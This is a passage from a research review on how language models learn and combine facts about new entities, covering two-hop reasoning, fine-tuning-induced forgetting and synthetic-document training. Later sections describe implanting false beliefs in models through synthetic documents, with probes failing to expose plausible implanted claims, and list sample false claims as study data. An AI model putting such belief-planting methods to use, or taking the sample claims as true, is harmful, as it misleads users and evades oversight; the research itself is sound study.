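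Ye and colleagues also showed that a model can be unable to use a bridge entity that researchers can decode from its activations. They could decode the right bridge entity 81.3% of the time at a stage when the model could not yet use the isolated facts in two-hop questions. Later, activations for the same bridge became more alike, whichever fact had led to it. The model began to succeed as the activations from isolated facts moved towards those from facts it had practised combining. Finding "Hay" in the activations after "Russ's spouse" would therefore not show that a model could use Hay in the next step.

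### The cost of storing a fact twice

Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025) offer another explanation in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*. A model may need to store a fact twice, in its earlier layers for use as a first hop and in its later layers for use as a second hop.

They tested this by estimating how much information models had to store. For *N* people with *R* relations each, the approximate requirements are:

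- one copy of each fact: N × R × log₂N bits
- two copies of each fact: 2 × N × R × log₂N bits
- a separate answer to every two-hop question: N × R² × log₂N bits

Earlier work had found that a model can store about two bits per parameter. Johnston and colleagues trained models with 250,000 to 15 million parameters on up to 250,000 invented people. The models' capacity for two-hop questions best fitted an estimate that assumes they store each fact twice, once for use in each hop. With written reasoning, one copy seemed to be enough. The models also answered held-out questions only when training had used the first fact as a first hop and the second as a second hop, as would be expected if each hop needs its own copy.

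The evidence is indirect, because the researchers measured only about 1.6 bits per parameter on single facts and their probes did not find the intermediate answers. But the account could explain why pretrained facts combine more easily. Hochman and colleagues found deeper alternative layers for most pretrained facts, which suggests that Llama may have had a copy of the fact about Scala's creator in a later layer.

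But a late copy can't be enough by itself, because the model still failed when Balesni and colleagues put the birthplaces in later layers than the marriages. The late copy also has to respond to "Hay" in the form the earlier layers produce, so the explanation still depends on the bridge.

### Exposure to combined facts in pretraining

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* that facts learned in pretraining often fail to combine too, which suggests that fine-tuning is not the main cause of the failure. They pretrained GPT-2 models on 100,000 invented people, using Allen-Zhu and Li's method of five reworded and reordered biographies per person. They also gave each person a friend and an enemy, so they could ask the models when someone's friend was born.

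The researchers divided the population into an exposed half and a held-out half. Everyone had ordinary biographies, but only people in the exposed half also appeared in text that combined two facts. Each person's friends and enemies came from that person's own half, so people in the held-out half never appeared in combined text. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on questions about three-quarters of the exposed people and tested them on the remaining quarter and on the held-out half.

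| Combined text about exposed people | Two-hop, exposed | Two-hop, held-out | Single facts, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% | 97% |
| Sentences that name the friend | 2% | 2% | 89% |
| Sentences that don't name the friend | 54% | 1% | 75% |
| Structured records that don't name the friend | 71% | 1% | 40% |
| Sentences and records of both kinds | 76% | 1% | 82% |

The models recalled 97% of single facts about the held-out people but answered two-hop questions about them at chance level. No kind of combined text about other people helped. Some kinds reduced recall of single facts, but lower recall doesn't explain the failure, because the models failed even when they answered both underlying questions correctly. A model with a Llama-style architecture showed the same pattern.

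The model may have answered questions about exposed people by recalling sentences rather than combining facts. The added text included sentences such as "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford", which state the combined answer outright. Fine-tuning hadn't included the question of where his friend was born, but the model could have answered it by recalling that sentence. Its accuracy on three-hop questions, whose answers no text stated, was only 1–2% even for exposed people, which also suggests that it had not learned a general way to combine facts.

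Sentences that did name the friend, such as "Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford", hardly helped. The model can predict "Ashford" from Delia Crane's name without connecting the city with Marcus. Allen-Zhu and Li's basic biographies allowed a similar shortcut.

Combining facts without written reasoning does not always require exposure to combined text in pretraining, although Karmim and colleagues conclude that it does. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, Venuto and Venuto (2026) trained a small GPT-2-style model on symbolic facts, 5% of which never appeared in two-hop training questions. Normally, the model scored close to zero on two-hop questions made from those facts. The researchers then repeated each individual fact with a placeholder token, so that its relation appeared where the second relation appears in a two-hop question. After long training, the model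 answered essentially all of the questions correctly.

This worked only when the model also had two-hop practice with the other 95% of facts and those facts also appeared in the new format. When only the isolated 5% appeared in that format, the model failed. Identity bridges without any two-hop practice also failed, on data more complex than most of what Lin and colleagues had used. So a model doesn't have to see a particular fact in a combination, but the fact has to share a format with facts it has learned to combine. The requirement seems looser with written reasoning. In *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that small models could use facts in written chains of reasoning after seeing those facts only by themselves.

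These results make several explanations of the failure with Russ and Hay less likely. Fine-tuning can't be the whole cause, because pretrained facts about the held-out people also failed to combine. Poor recall and a lack of varied wording can't be the whole cause either, because the models knew the single facts and had read each biography in five versions. General practice at combining facts isn't enough, because it didn't carry over to the held-out people or to the 243 test triplets. The remaining explanations concern whether training has prepared the particular bridge and its facts for use in the middle of a chain.

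A taught bridge could in principle have that preparation. Hay appeared in only two facts, once as an answer and once as a subject, while pretraining text mentions Scala in both roles in many contexts. Fine-tuning a model on dozens of facts about Hay, some with Hay as the answer and others with Hay as the subject, would show whether the obstacle is that Hay is new or that the model has read so little about it.

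## What fine-tuning on new entities does to recall and to entities already known

Most people who fine-tune a model on new facts mainly want it to answer direct questions about them without forgetting what it already knew. Large studies of models' answers show which new facts a model retains and how learning them can damage its recall of older ones. Proposed explanations for this damage also concern representation. One is that the representations of the old names change, and another is that the model no longer attends enough to names.

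### What makes a new entity easy or hard to learn

Zhao and colleagues began their grid of experiments with two extremes. In one, they fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro on conversations rewritten in one of ten tones, such as sarcastic or melancholic. Another model could then match its replies to the right tone 96.3% of the time. In the other, training on Wikipedia articles gave 11% accuracy. The two tasks differ in many ways, and the researchers used the grid to vary these differences separately.

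Each real entity, taken from a short Wikipedia article, had an invented counterpart. The Swiss referee Gottfried Dienst was matched with Gotthard Dietrich, and a comb jelly from the Red Sea with a fictional relative from the Aldabra Atoll. A third group was personas for the model to adopt, such as a park ranger at Yosemite. The facts taught about all three groups were invented, so the model had to learn something new even about the real entities. Each dataset taught 20, 200 or 4,000 facts, with about 10,000 characters of text per fact. The tests included only questions that a model could answer reliably when the information was in the prompt.

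The format of the training text mattered much more than whether the entity was real, fictional or a persona. Training on question-answer pairs gave the best or nearly best results on every kind of test except multi-step reasoning. It even beat training on Wikipedia-style articles when the test was to fill in blanks in such articles. *Data Doping or True Intelligence?* found that the training task had a similar effect. Models retained 48% of the new knowledge after training on tasks like question answering, but only 17% after training to translate text with the same facts and 20% after training to convert it into a structured data format.

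Numbers were harder to learn than other facts. The models' wrong answers were nearly always of the right order of magnitude but often far off, such as 912 donors instead of 578, so the models had apparently learned only roughly how large the number should be. Accuracy also fell as the number of facts rose from 20 to 4,000, although the researchers increased the amount of text and training in proportion.

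The small effect of entity type is weaker evidence about familiarity than it seems, because many of the real entities were probably almost as unfamiliar to the model as the fictional ones. Zhao and colleagues chose real entities with very short articles so that the invented facts would be less likely to contradict common knowledge. The experiment doesn't show whether a model learns a new fact more easily about Abraham Lincoln than about an invented person.

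### Learning new facts and losing old ones

Zhao and colleagues measured what models gained from fine-tuning. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) instead measured hallucinations, here meaning wrong answers to questions that the model could answer before fine-tuning.

They first sorted facts by how well Google's PaLM 2-S knew them. They asked the model about each fact using ten different sets of example questions, and each time recorded its top answer and 16 randomly sampled ones. A fact was *highly known* if the top answer was always right, *maybe known* if it was sometimes right, and *weakly known* if only sampled answers were ever right. If the model never gave the right answer, the fact was *unknown*. These were real facts, and "unknown" described the fact rather than the entity, so the model may have known some of the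 entities quite well.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized sets of questions from each category and tested it on different entities. The table shows accuracy at the best stopping point (roughly five to ten passes through the data) and after 50 passes.

| Facts in training | All test facts, best point | Highly known test facts, best point | All test facts, 50 passes | Highly known test facts, 50 passes |
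|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 98.7% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 98.4% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 95.0% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 95.6% | 25.8% | 55.8% |

A model trained for 50 passes over unknown facts got nearly half of the highly known facts wrong. Stopping training early avoided most of these errors because the model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When trained on a mix of both, the model had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones by the best stopping point, and removing the unknown facts from training made almost no difference at that point.

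Across the mixed datasets, a simple formula described the relationship well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned ÷ all training facts) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned ÷ all training facts)

For a dataset with equal numbers of known and unknown facts, the formula gives about 40.6% when the model has learned all the known facts and none of the unknown ones. Once it has learned both, the estimate falls to 36.4%. The model also got worse at kinds of question that weren't in the training data. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are located could make it worse at naming companies' founders.

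In another experiment, Gekhman and colleagues kept the unknown questions but replaced their answers with "I don't know". With the original answers, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% after long training. With the replacements, the model answered just over half of the test questions, and its accuracy on those stayed at 61.8%. The accuracy figures for the two models aren't comparable, because the second model could skip hard questions. But the second model's accuracy didn't decline, which suggests that the harm comes from learning new answers and not simply from training on unfamiliar names.

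The study used one model, now several generations old. Its practical advice has held up better than its pessimistic conclusion about teaching new facts, because Zhao and colleagues later showed how much the result depends on the training format. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) also got the best results from mixing known and new facts when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA.

### How a model can learn to ignore a name

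Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, offer an explanation for such losses. A model can often guess a plausible answer without using the name in the question, for instance "actor" when asked about someone's occupation. If the name contributes little to the right answer during training, the model may learn to rely on the rest of the question instead.

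They prove this for a transformer with one layer and one attention head, in which a question consists of a name and a token for the type of question. Let α be the share of attention on the name. The score of each possible answer is then:

score = α × (score from the name) + (1 − α) × (score from the question)

A fact's *salience* is the score that the name gives to the right answer. It measures how strongly the model has stored the fact. Suppose the question about occupations gives "actor" a score of 2 and other jobs 0. One person's name gives "chemist" a score of 6, and another's gives "botanist" a score of 3. Neither name adds to the score for "actor".

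| Attention on the name | "Chemist" | "Botanist" | "Actor" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 30% | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

The model gets both people right when 50% of the attention is on the name. At 30%, it calls the botanist an actor, although the stored fact hasn't changed. It still recalls the strongly stored fact about the chemist.

Training shifts attention towards whichever token does more to raise the probability of the right answer. For a poorly stored fact, this is often the question token rather than the name. Every question of the same type contains that token, so the shift reduces attention to all names in such questions, including those of well-known people. Training on well-stored facts increases attention to the names instead.

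To test the idea in Llama-2-7B, Ghosal and colleagues made two training sets, one about popular entities and one about obscure ones. Both sets used the same three questions, and the answers never varied. The country was always the USA, the sport always soccer and the occupation always actor. They tested the models only on questions with other answers. Accuracy was 44.5% after training on popular entities and 37.4% after training on obscure ones, compared with 20.1% without fine-tuning. Attention to names was also higher in the model trained on popular entities. The two models did about equally well on the most popular test entities, but the model trained on popular entities did better on less popular ones, as the theory predicts for weakly stored facts.

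This test makes it unusually easy for the model to learn to ignore the name, because each question type had only one answer in training. But training on well-known facts also scored 4 to 7 points higher on three ordinary question sets. Ghosal and colleagues studied obscure facts that the model had probably seen in pretraining. A taught entity is a more extreme case, because its name initially doesn't help the model answer correctly.

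### Attention to names during fine-tuning

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* tests this explanation on 3,000 invented people, each with a birth year, death year, university and major. The researchers first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on reworded biographies of 2,000 of them. They then used half of these "known" people in question-answer training and kept the other half for the test. The remaining 1,000 were new to the model when they appeared in the questions.

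A baseline model trained only on questions about known people. In each of four variants, the questions about one attribute concerned new people instead. Accuracy on that attribute for the known test people fell by more than half:

| Attribute taught with new people | Baseline accuracy | Accuracy of the variant |
|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 54.9% | 25.2% |
| Death year | 65.0% | 32.2% |
| Major | 51.9% | 24.4% |
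| University | 44.2% | 17.9% |

Recall of the other attributes, which fine-tuning still covered for known people, changed little. The damage was also much milder when the fine-tuning data included some questions about the affected attribute for known people. When it included none, even a small number of questions about new people accompanied a steep drop in recall of that attribute. Part of that drop may simply reflect a lack of training in retrieving the attribute for known people.

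The researchers then measured the model's attention to the person's name just before it produced the answer, averaged over layers 12–24 of 28. As the share of new people rose, both accuracy and attention to names fell. They found the same pattern in three other models, the largest with 32 billion parameters.

One experiment tested whether the change in attention causes the errors by adding a penalty that kept the outputs of the attention layers close to their original values. This greatly reduced errors on the affected attribute and on real-world questions. But attention to names on the real-world questions fell further with the penalty than without it, so less attention to names can't be the whole explanation for those errors. The penalty also constrains everything the attention layers output, so it may have reduced errors in some other way.

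The researchers' other remedy, KnownPatch, puts a few questions about known people at the end of training. They trained a model first on only new people and then on known people, who made up 20% of the total data. Accuracy on the invented test people came close to that of the baseline, and accuracy on real-world questions slightly exceeded it. Even a 5% patch worked better than mixing the same questions throughout training. KnownPatch also restored the model's attention to names.

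How far the damage spread depended mainly on wording. After training a model to say whether a new person's birth year was odd, the researchers asked about known people in several ways:

| Test question | Average drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Same wording | 25.6% |
| Similar wording, same meaning | 18.8% |
| Similar wording, different meaning (such as "even" for "odd") | 16.6% |
| Different wording, same meaning | 6.7% |
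| Different wording, different meaning | 5.9% |

These averages cover all twelve reasoning tasks in the study. They fit Ghosal and colleagues' account well, because a shift in attention that the model learned from certain words should reappear wherever those words appear.

### Interference between similar names

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, argue that fine-tuning on new facts worsens recall of known ones mainly because entities with similar representations interfere with each other. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 highly known facts and 8,000 unknown ones, then tested it on held-out highly known facts. Accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93% while the model was learning the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts.

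The researchers considered two other explanations. Fine-tuning might teach a model to answer every question confidently, even those it can't answer, or new facts might push out old ones because the model is running out of capacity. Under either explanation, the form of a new name shouldn't particularly matter. To test this, the researchers invented up to a million places and taught models which country each was in. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee".

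The models learned both kinds perfectly. A million realistic names cost 39 points of accuracy on the held-out facts, while a million identifiers cost at most four. Replacing pieces of the realistic names with random ones gave results in between. For 10,000 new places, the researchers compared the damage with how similar the names' representations were to those of real cities *before* fine-tuning:

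| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Drop on held-out facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Realistic, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Realistic, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Kaplan and colleagues also tracked the representations of the held-out names, measured at each name's last token in layer 14 of 28. These shifted by about 5% in all conditions while the model learned the question format. The shift stayed at about 5% during training on identifiers but reached about 11% during training on realistic names. Teaching a model about a new entity can therefore change how it represents an old one.

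Their theory treats the model's store of facts as a memory that links each name's vector, *k*, to an answer. When the model learns a new fact, the score of any answer for an old name changes by:

change = learning rate × (push towards that answer) × (k_new · k_old)

Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore raises the score of "Greece" for Milan in proportion to the overlap between the two names' vectors, and "Greece" may eventually score higher than "Italy". Wang and Sun's calculation for Tom Smith and Tom Stone has the same form.

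The theory predicts that forgetting grows with the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with the old name. With the similarities in the table, this product is about 5,000 for 10,000 realistic names (10,000 × 0.71²) and about 200,000 for a million identifiers (1,000,000 × 0.45²), yet the identifiers caused less forgetting. The measured similarity therefore can't be the overlap that determines forgetting, perhaps because part of it is common to almost all names. Kaplan and colleagues present the theory as qualitative, and the experiments support its main idea better than its numerical predictions.

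### Learning new facts without losing old ones

Kaplan and colleagues' remedy is *self-distillation*. They trained the model on known facts for one pass, so that it learned the question format, and saved a frozen copy. They then trained it on known and unknown facts together, with an extra penalty whenever its predictions moved away from those of the copy:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × (difference between the model's predictions and the copy's)

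They set λ to 1. In another experiment, they limited which weights could change during ordinary training.

| Training | New facts learned | Accuracy on held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, all weights | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Only feedforward weights | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Only attention weights | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Self-distillation, all weights | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| All weights, no unknown facts | – | 95.8% |

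With self-distillation, the model learned nearly as many new facts as with ordinary training, and its accuracy on old facts fell only about two points from its peak. The benefit was similar for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Methods that only restrict how far the weights move, including LoRA, left accuracy on the held-out facts at 80–83%.

The penalty worked equally well when the researchers applied it only to the copy's 76 most likely tokens at each position, but not when they chose 76 tokens at random. It therefore seems to work by preserving the relative probabilities of plausible answers, such as Italy and Greece. With self-distillation, the old names' representations also moved no more than they did during training on random identifiers.

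Self-distillation also helped with more realistic data. On 15,000 general instructions and responses, accuracy on known facts fell 7.4 points from its peak with ordinary fine-tuning and 1.7 points with self-distillation. The test had only 229 questions, but the effect was in the same direction as in the main experiment.

### Where the explanations agree and conflict

Both explanations treat the damage as a side effect of updates that affect more than the new entity. In the attention account, the update spreads through the wording that questions share, and in the interference account, it spreads through similarities between names. Both are compatible with the benefits of including known facts in training, and neither requires the model to have lost the old facts.

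The freezing experiment favours interference as the explanation. Kaplan and colleagues' model forgot just as much when its attention weights were frozen, and hardly anything when only those weights could change. The result with random identifiers also supports interference. Those questions had the same wording as questions about real places, so if the model had learned a general habit of ignoring names, its recall of real places should have suffered too.

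But the freezing experiment is not a fair test of the attention account. Half of its training facts were highly known, and Ghosal and colleagues' theory predicts that such facts keep attention on names. In the attention study, by contrast, the severe losses came from attributes that the model was trained on only for new people. Freezing the attention weights also doesn't freeze the attention pattern, because changes in the feedforward layers alter the vectors used to compute attention.

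The studies also disagree about timing. Gekhman and colleagues and Kaplan and colleagues found that the damage grew as the model learned the new facts. In the attention study, accuracy on the affected attribute was already 52% below the baseline after one pass and 49% below it after 20, when the model had learned over 95% of the new facts. If the damage came mainly from storing those facts, it should have grown. A poor reading habit, which a model could pick up early, and the lack of practice on known people both fit this result better.

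Poor attention may therefore cause most of the damage when training contains only unfamiliar facts of some type, while interference may cause most of it when known facts keep attention in place but the new names resemble old ones. Researchers could test this by teaching a model only about random identifiers, with no known facts mixed in. The attention account predicts substantial damage, while the interference account predicts little. It would also help to measure both attention to names and movement of their representations in the same model, which neither study did.

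### A fact that is stored but not read

KnownPatch provides the best evidence here that a model can hold a fact and fail to use it. The late questions never mentioned the test people, so they couldn't have retaught the missing facts. Recall improved even for attributes the patch didn't cover. The model must still have held much of the information, though the experiment doesn't show that this information was stored at the names.

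The same could happen with a taught entity. Fine-tuning might add an invented person's university to the vector at the name while training the model to attend less to names from the last token. A probe at the name would find the university, but the model might still answer a question about it incorrectly. One could check for this by teaching a model about new people, adding a short KnownPatch about *other* people, and testing whether the model gets better at recalling the new people when questions are worded in unfamiliar ways.

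A model can still learn new facts with reduced attention, as the 95% after 20 passes shows, but it must take enough from the name to tell one person from another. In Ghosal and colleagues' model, low attention prevents recall of weakly stored facts but not strongly stored ones. A fact repeated 20 times in training may therefore be easier to recall than an older fact about a real person, even if the model knows much more about the real person overall.

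Kaplan and colleagues' results also give researchers more reason to choose invented names carefully. Realistic names such as Bergadena interfere with real ones, which suggests that the model processes both with many of the same mechanisms. Random identifiers seem to stay more separate, although the model learns facts about them just as well. Experiments with aliases such as "xyzab" may therefore show a model storing facts differently than it would for an ordinary new person or town.

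## Entities and claims taught through synthetic documents

Most of the experiments so far taught each entity through short sentences, short biographies or question-answer pairs. Synthetic documents are longer and more varied. An entity may appear in a news report, a textbook chapter and a company memo, each of which mentions different details about it.

Training on varied synthetic documents is likely to give a model a fuller representation of an entity. Small models trained on varied biographies learned to tie facts to names, and varied documents should have a similar effect. These documents also use a name both as a subject and as an answer, which may help with reversed and two-hop questions.

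If this reasoning is right, varied documents should improve recall more than simple rewording does. The model should also be able to use the facts in contexts unlike the training text, and its activations at the entity's name should contain more of those facts. Researchers have good evidence on recall and use, but almost none on these activations.

### Writing out the links between entities

Yang, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Continued Pretraining*, tried to teach Llama 3 8B the contents of 265 articles and short books, about 1.3 million tokens in all. Their method, EntiGraph, has three steps:

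1. GPT-4 reads an article and lists its important entities. For an article about American dentistry, these include dentists, fluoride, enamel and checkups.
2. GPT-4 reads the article again and writes about how two or three of the entities relate to each other in it. Doing this for many combinations produced 455 million tokens, 350 times as much text as the originals.
3. Llama 3 8B trains on this text as it did in pretraining, mixed with some general text.

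The test had 4,609 four-option multiple-choice questions. Each question named the article and its author, and the model could reason in writing before answering.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 39.5% |
| After training on the original articles | 38.2% |
| After training on the EntiGraph text | 56.2% |
| Llama 3 8B with relevant passages in the prompt | 60.4% |
| EntiGraph training and passages in the prompt | 62.6% |

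Training on the articles themselves didn't improve accuracy, while training on EntiGraph's synthetic text gave about 80% of the improvement that came from letting the model see the passages as it answered. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of synthetic text, so each doubling added a similar number of points. Adding more paraphrases of the articles helped much less, and the researchers stopped generating them at 38 million tokens.

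The text GPT-4 generated may have included information about these articles that Llama lacked. To check, Yang and colleagues generated 334 million tokens with Llama 3.1 8B instead. Accuracy was lower but rose at the same rate, so most of the benefit probably came from the articles.

"Synthetic continued pretraining" uses a simplified account of memory to explain why EntiGraph's synthetic texts help a language model learn. Let M(x, y) be 1 if the model can recall y when it reads x, and 0 otherwise. The account assumes that the model memorises the pairs it reads about and infers nothing further. Suppose an article connects fluoride with enamel in one passage and enamel with dentists in another. Training on the article sets M(fluoride, enamel) and M(enamel, dentists) to 1, but M(fluoride, dentists) stays at 0. When EntiGraph picks fluoride and dentists, it follows the chain through enamel and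 writes a text that connects them directly. Training on that text sets M(fluoride, dentists) to 1.

After *t* rounds of this, the share of pairs that the model knows is approximately:

share known = p + C × (1 − Σ μₖ(1 − aₖ)ᵗ)

Here *p* is the share that the articles state directly, and *C* depends on how many pairs a chain of stated links can connect. Some pairs fill in faster than others, so the sum divides them into groups, where μₖ is the size of group *k* and aₖ is its rate. The formula predicts linear growth, then logarithmic growth, then a plateau, and it fits the measured accuracy closely.

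Each row of M lists everything the model can recall from one name, so EntiGraph fills in an entity's row. M doesn't specify where in the network recall happens, so although this resembles subject enrichment, the extra links could equally well be stored in the late layers at the last token. In this account, GPT-4 does all the inferring, and Llama only has to memorise more answers.

### Learning the facts or learning the style

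Llama 3 8B scored well above the 25% expected from guessing before it had trained on any of this text, so it could infer some answers or had already learned some of the articles' content. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) avoided prior knowledge by using 100 invented events. GPT-4o expanded each event into a structured sheet of people, places and other details, then used the sheet to write documents in five styles: news articles, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts. It also wrote questions, and the researchers tested models only on those that GPT-4o couldn't answer without the documents.

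Llama and Gemma models trained on ordinary web text with 5% fictional documents mixed in became more accurate on multiple-choice questions about the fictional events, and larger models improved more. When fictional documents made up 50% or 100% of the training text, the models appeared to memorise the wording without learning anything more general. Leaving out all the news articles or all the blog posts made little difference.

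Training on the structured sheets alone helped least, although the model memorised them almost perfectly. This result supports training on varied documents, but there were far fewer sheets than documents, so training also repeated each sheet much more often. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of variety from that of repetition.

A second result makes the gains harder to interpret. In one version, the researchers trained a model on documents about two-thirds of the events and tested it on all of them. Accuracy rose almost as much on questions about the remaining third as on questions about the events in the training text. Training on web text alone had no such effect. The model must have learned something about what GPT-4o's fictional events are generally like, which helped it choose plausible answers. Some events may also have overlapped, since the researchers found many duplicate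 questions.

An increase in accuracy after training on synthetic documents can overstate how much a model has learned about a particular entity. The difference in accuracy between taught and untaught entities of the same kind is a better measure. Yang and colleagues trained on all 265 articles, so they had no untaught ones to compare.

### From documents to beliefs

Slocum and colleagues used synthetic documents to make models treat false claims as true. For each claim, they started from a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true. A language model then proposed document types, came up with ideas for each type, wrote the documents and revised them. Each document was about 500 tokens long, so 40,000 of them came to about 20 million tokens.

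Training on these documents alone made models bring up the claim in unrelated conversations. The researchers reduced this by adding 40,000 ordinary web documents and putting a short marker at the start of each synthetic one. The marker was part of the input, but the model wasn't trained to predict it, so the model could learn to raise the topic mainly when the marker was present. They trained Llama 3.3 70B with LoRA, one claim at a time.

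Their 24 claims fall into four grades of plausibility:

| Grade | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| After the knowledge cutoff | 5 | The United States abandoned its April 2025 tariff plan within days |

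The researchers compared synthetic documents with two alternatives. The first was a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model reads before a conversation. Claude wrote 20 persuasive prompts for each claim, and the researchers used the most effective one. The second was AlphaEdit, which directly changes the weights of an MLP layer so that a subject leads to a new answer. AlphaEdit works on single sentences, so they had to break each description into many small edits.

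AlphaEdit mostly failed to produce beliefs that the model could use. Prompting and synthetic documents both succeeded on tasks such as writing code for a smart oven, except with some egregious claims. When the researchers told the model that it had learned something false and should reason from first principles, the prompted beliefs largely collapsed. Most beliefs from documents survived both this and a four-turn debate with a model that argued against them. Egregious claims were less secure. For example, a model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but could also identify it as an error in someone else's text.

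The researchers also varied the number of distinct prompts used to generate the documents, down to paraphrases of a single description, while keeping the total at 40,000 documents. Variety had little effect on answers to direct questions about the claim but a large effect on answers to indirect ones, such as estimates that depend on the claim through several steps. Because the amount of text stayed the same, this is the cleanest evidence that varied documents teach a model to use a fact more widely. The beliefs also carried over to questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the documents were in English.

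### Truth probes on implanted claims

A model could act on a claim while its activations still represent the claim as false. To test for this, Slocum and colleagues trained a linear probe on 200 true and false statements about the categories that real entities belong to, such as whether something is a company or a plant. The probe used layer 35 activations at the last token. For each question about a claim, they applied the probe to two answers, one consistent with the claim and one consistent with reality. They counted the implanted belief as present only if the probe labelled the false answer true and the true answer false.

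By this measure, synthetic documents succeeded for most claims not graded egregious. Prompting did too, even though the model abandoned prompted beliefs under pressure. The probe seems to detect what the model treats as true in its current context, which a prompt can change temporarily. Adding the instruction to scrutinise its beliefs shifted the probe's results more for the prompted model than for the one trained on documents.

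They also ran a stricter test in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a single model, and left 20 other topics out of its fine-tuning. They then trained a probe to separate truth from falsehood on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for every topic. Without the implanted true claims, a probe could succeed just by recognising recent training, which the training-order axis shows is possible.

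| Grade | General truth probe | Probe trained to expose implanted claims |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | Mixed, weakest for the most absurd | Exposed them |
| Subtle | Mostly labelled them true | Exposed them |
| Before the cutoff | Mostly labelled them true | Missed 3 of 5 |
| After the cutoff | Mostly labelled them true | Missed all of them |

So the researchers found no single direction that separated the most plausible implanted claims from genuine knowledge. When they removed the implanted true claims from the probe's training data, the probe could also use signs of synthetic text. It became better at exposing claims from before the cutoff but still missed all those from after the cutoff.

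The model doesn't necessarily disbelieve a claim that the probe classifies as false. To see what such a probe relies on, the researchers compared its direction with the features of a sparse autoencoder. The 20 most closely related features included expected ones, for conspiracy theories and false statements about geography and history, but also one for impossible hypothetical scenarios, such as a snail crawling around the moon. All of these features pointed towards "false".

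Features for normal or cautious things pointed towards "true", possibly because of how the documents were written. The documents contain words for surprise far more often than ordinary web text, because the language model that wrote them kept presenting the claims as unexpected discoveries, and the probe may partly detect that tone. The analysis combines all the topics, so it doesn't show which features helped the probe detect the egregious claims and which helped it detect the subtle ones.

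They also trained Qwen3-1.7B on synthetic documents and measured the average change in its activations on 2,000 samples of unrelated web text. When they decoded this change into words, many were related to the implanted claim. The training had therefore shifted the model towards the topic everywhere, even at unrelated words. A researcher who decoded taught facts at a taught name could mistake this general shift for enrichment of the name. Decoding other names in the same model would reveal the mistake, and mixing more web text into the training reduces the shift.

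A small probe study of Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters suggests that training on a false claim also makes a model's activations separate ordinary true and false statements less clearly. In the 8B model, training on one of three false claims reduced the gap between the probe's average scores for true and false statements from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on either of two sets of ordinary dialogues barely changed the gap, but training on a set of mathematics problems lowered it to 0.75, so some of the effect may come from the change of subject matter and not from the falsehoods.

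### Learning a claim from documents that deny it

Slocum and colleagues put a warning at the top of every synthetic document saying that it was false. The warnings weakened only the egregious beliefs, even though the models could easily tell from them, when asked, that the documents were false. This suggests that models don't weigh the evidence in their training text, since the warnings should otherwise have stopped them from believing the documents.

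Later experiments in 2026 found the same effect, now called negation neglect, with much heavier warnings. Researchers fine-tuned a Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion parameters on six false claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. The table shows how often the model's answers agreed with the claims:

| What the model read | Average belief |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the claims | 2.5% |
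| Training documents that state the claims as true | 92.4% |
| The same documents, with warnings before and after the text | 88.6% |
| Training documents with warnings and the true version of events | 39.9% |
| Documents with warnings in the prompt, without training | 15.3% |

Labelling the documents as fiction didn't help either, as average belief in a smaller Qwen3.5 model still rose above 97%. Negation worked when it was part of the claim. After training on documents that said Sheeran did *not* win, or that similarly treated another claim as a myth, belief was 0% for one claim and 7% for the other.

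The researchers think that training favours solutions in which the model treats the claim as true. A model can learn to reject the claim while still predicting the documents well, but further training tends to undo this. The result also fits a simpler explanation, in which each sentence strengthens the link between its words, and a warning several sentences away does little to weaken the link between Sheeran and the race.

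This means a model may learn an invented person from documents marked as fiction and then treat that person as real. It also means a document's effect on a model's beliefs depends little on whether the model would find it convincing. Slocum and colleagues found that it made no difference whether the documents cited famous institutions, invented ones or none.

### Beliefs set by the prompt

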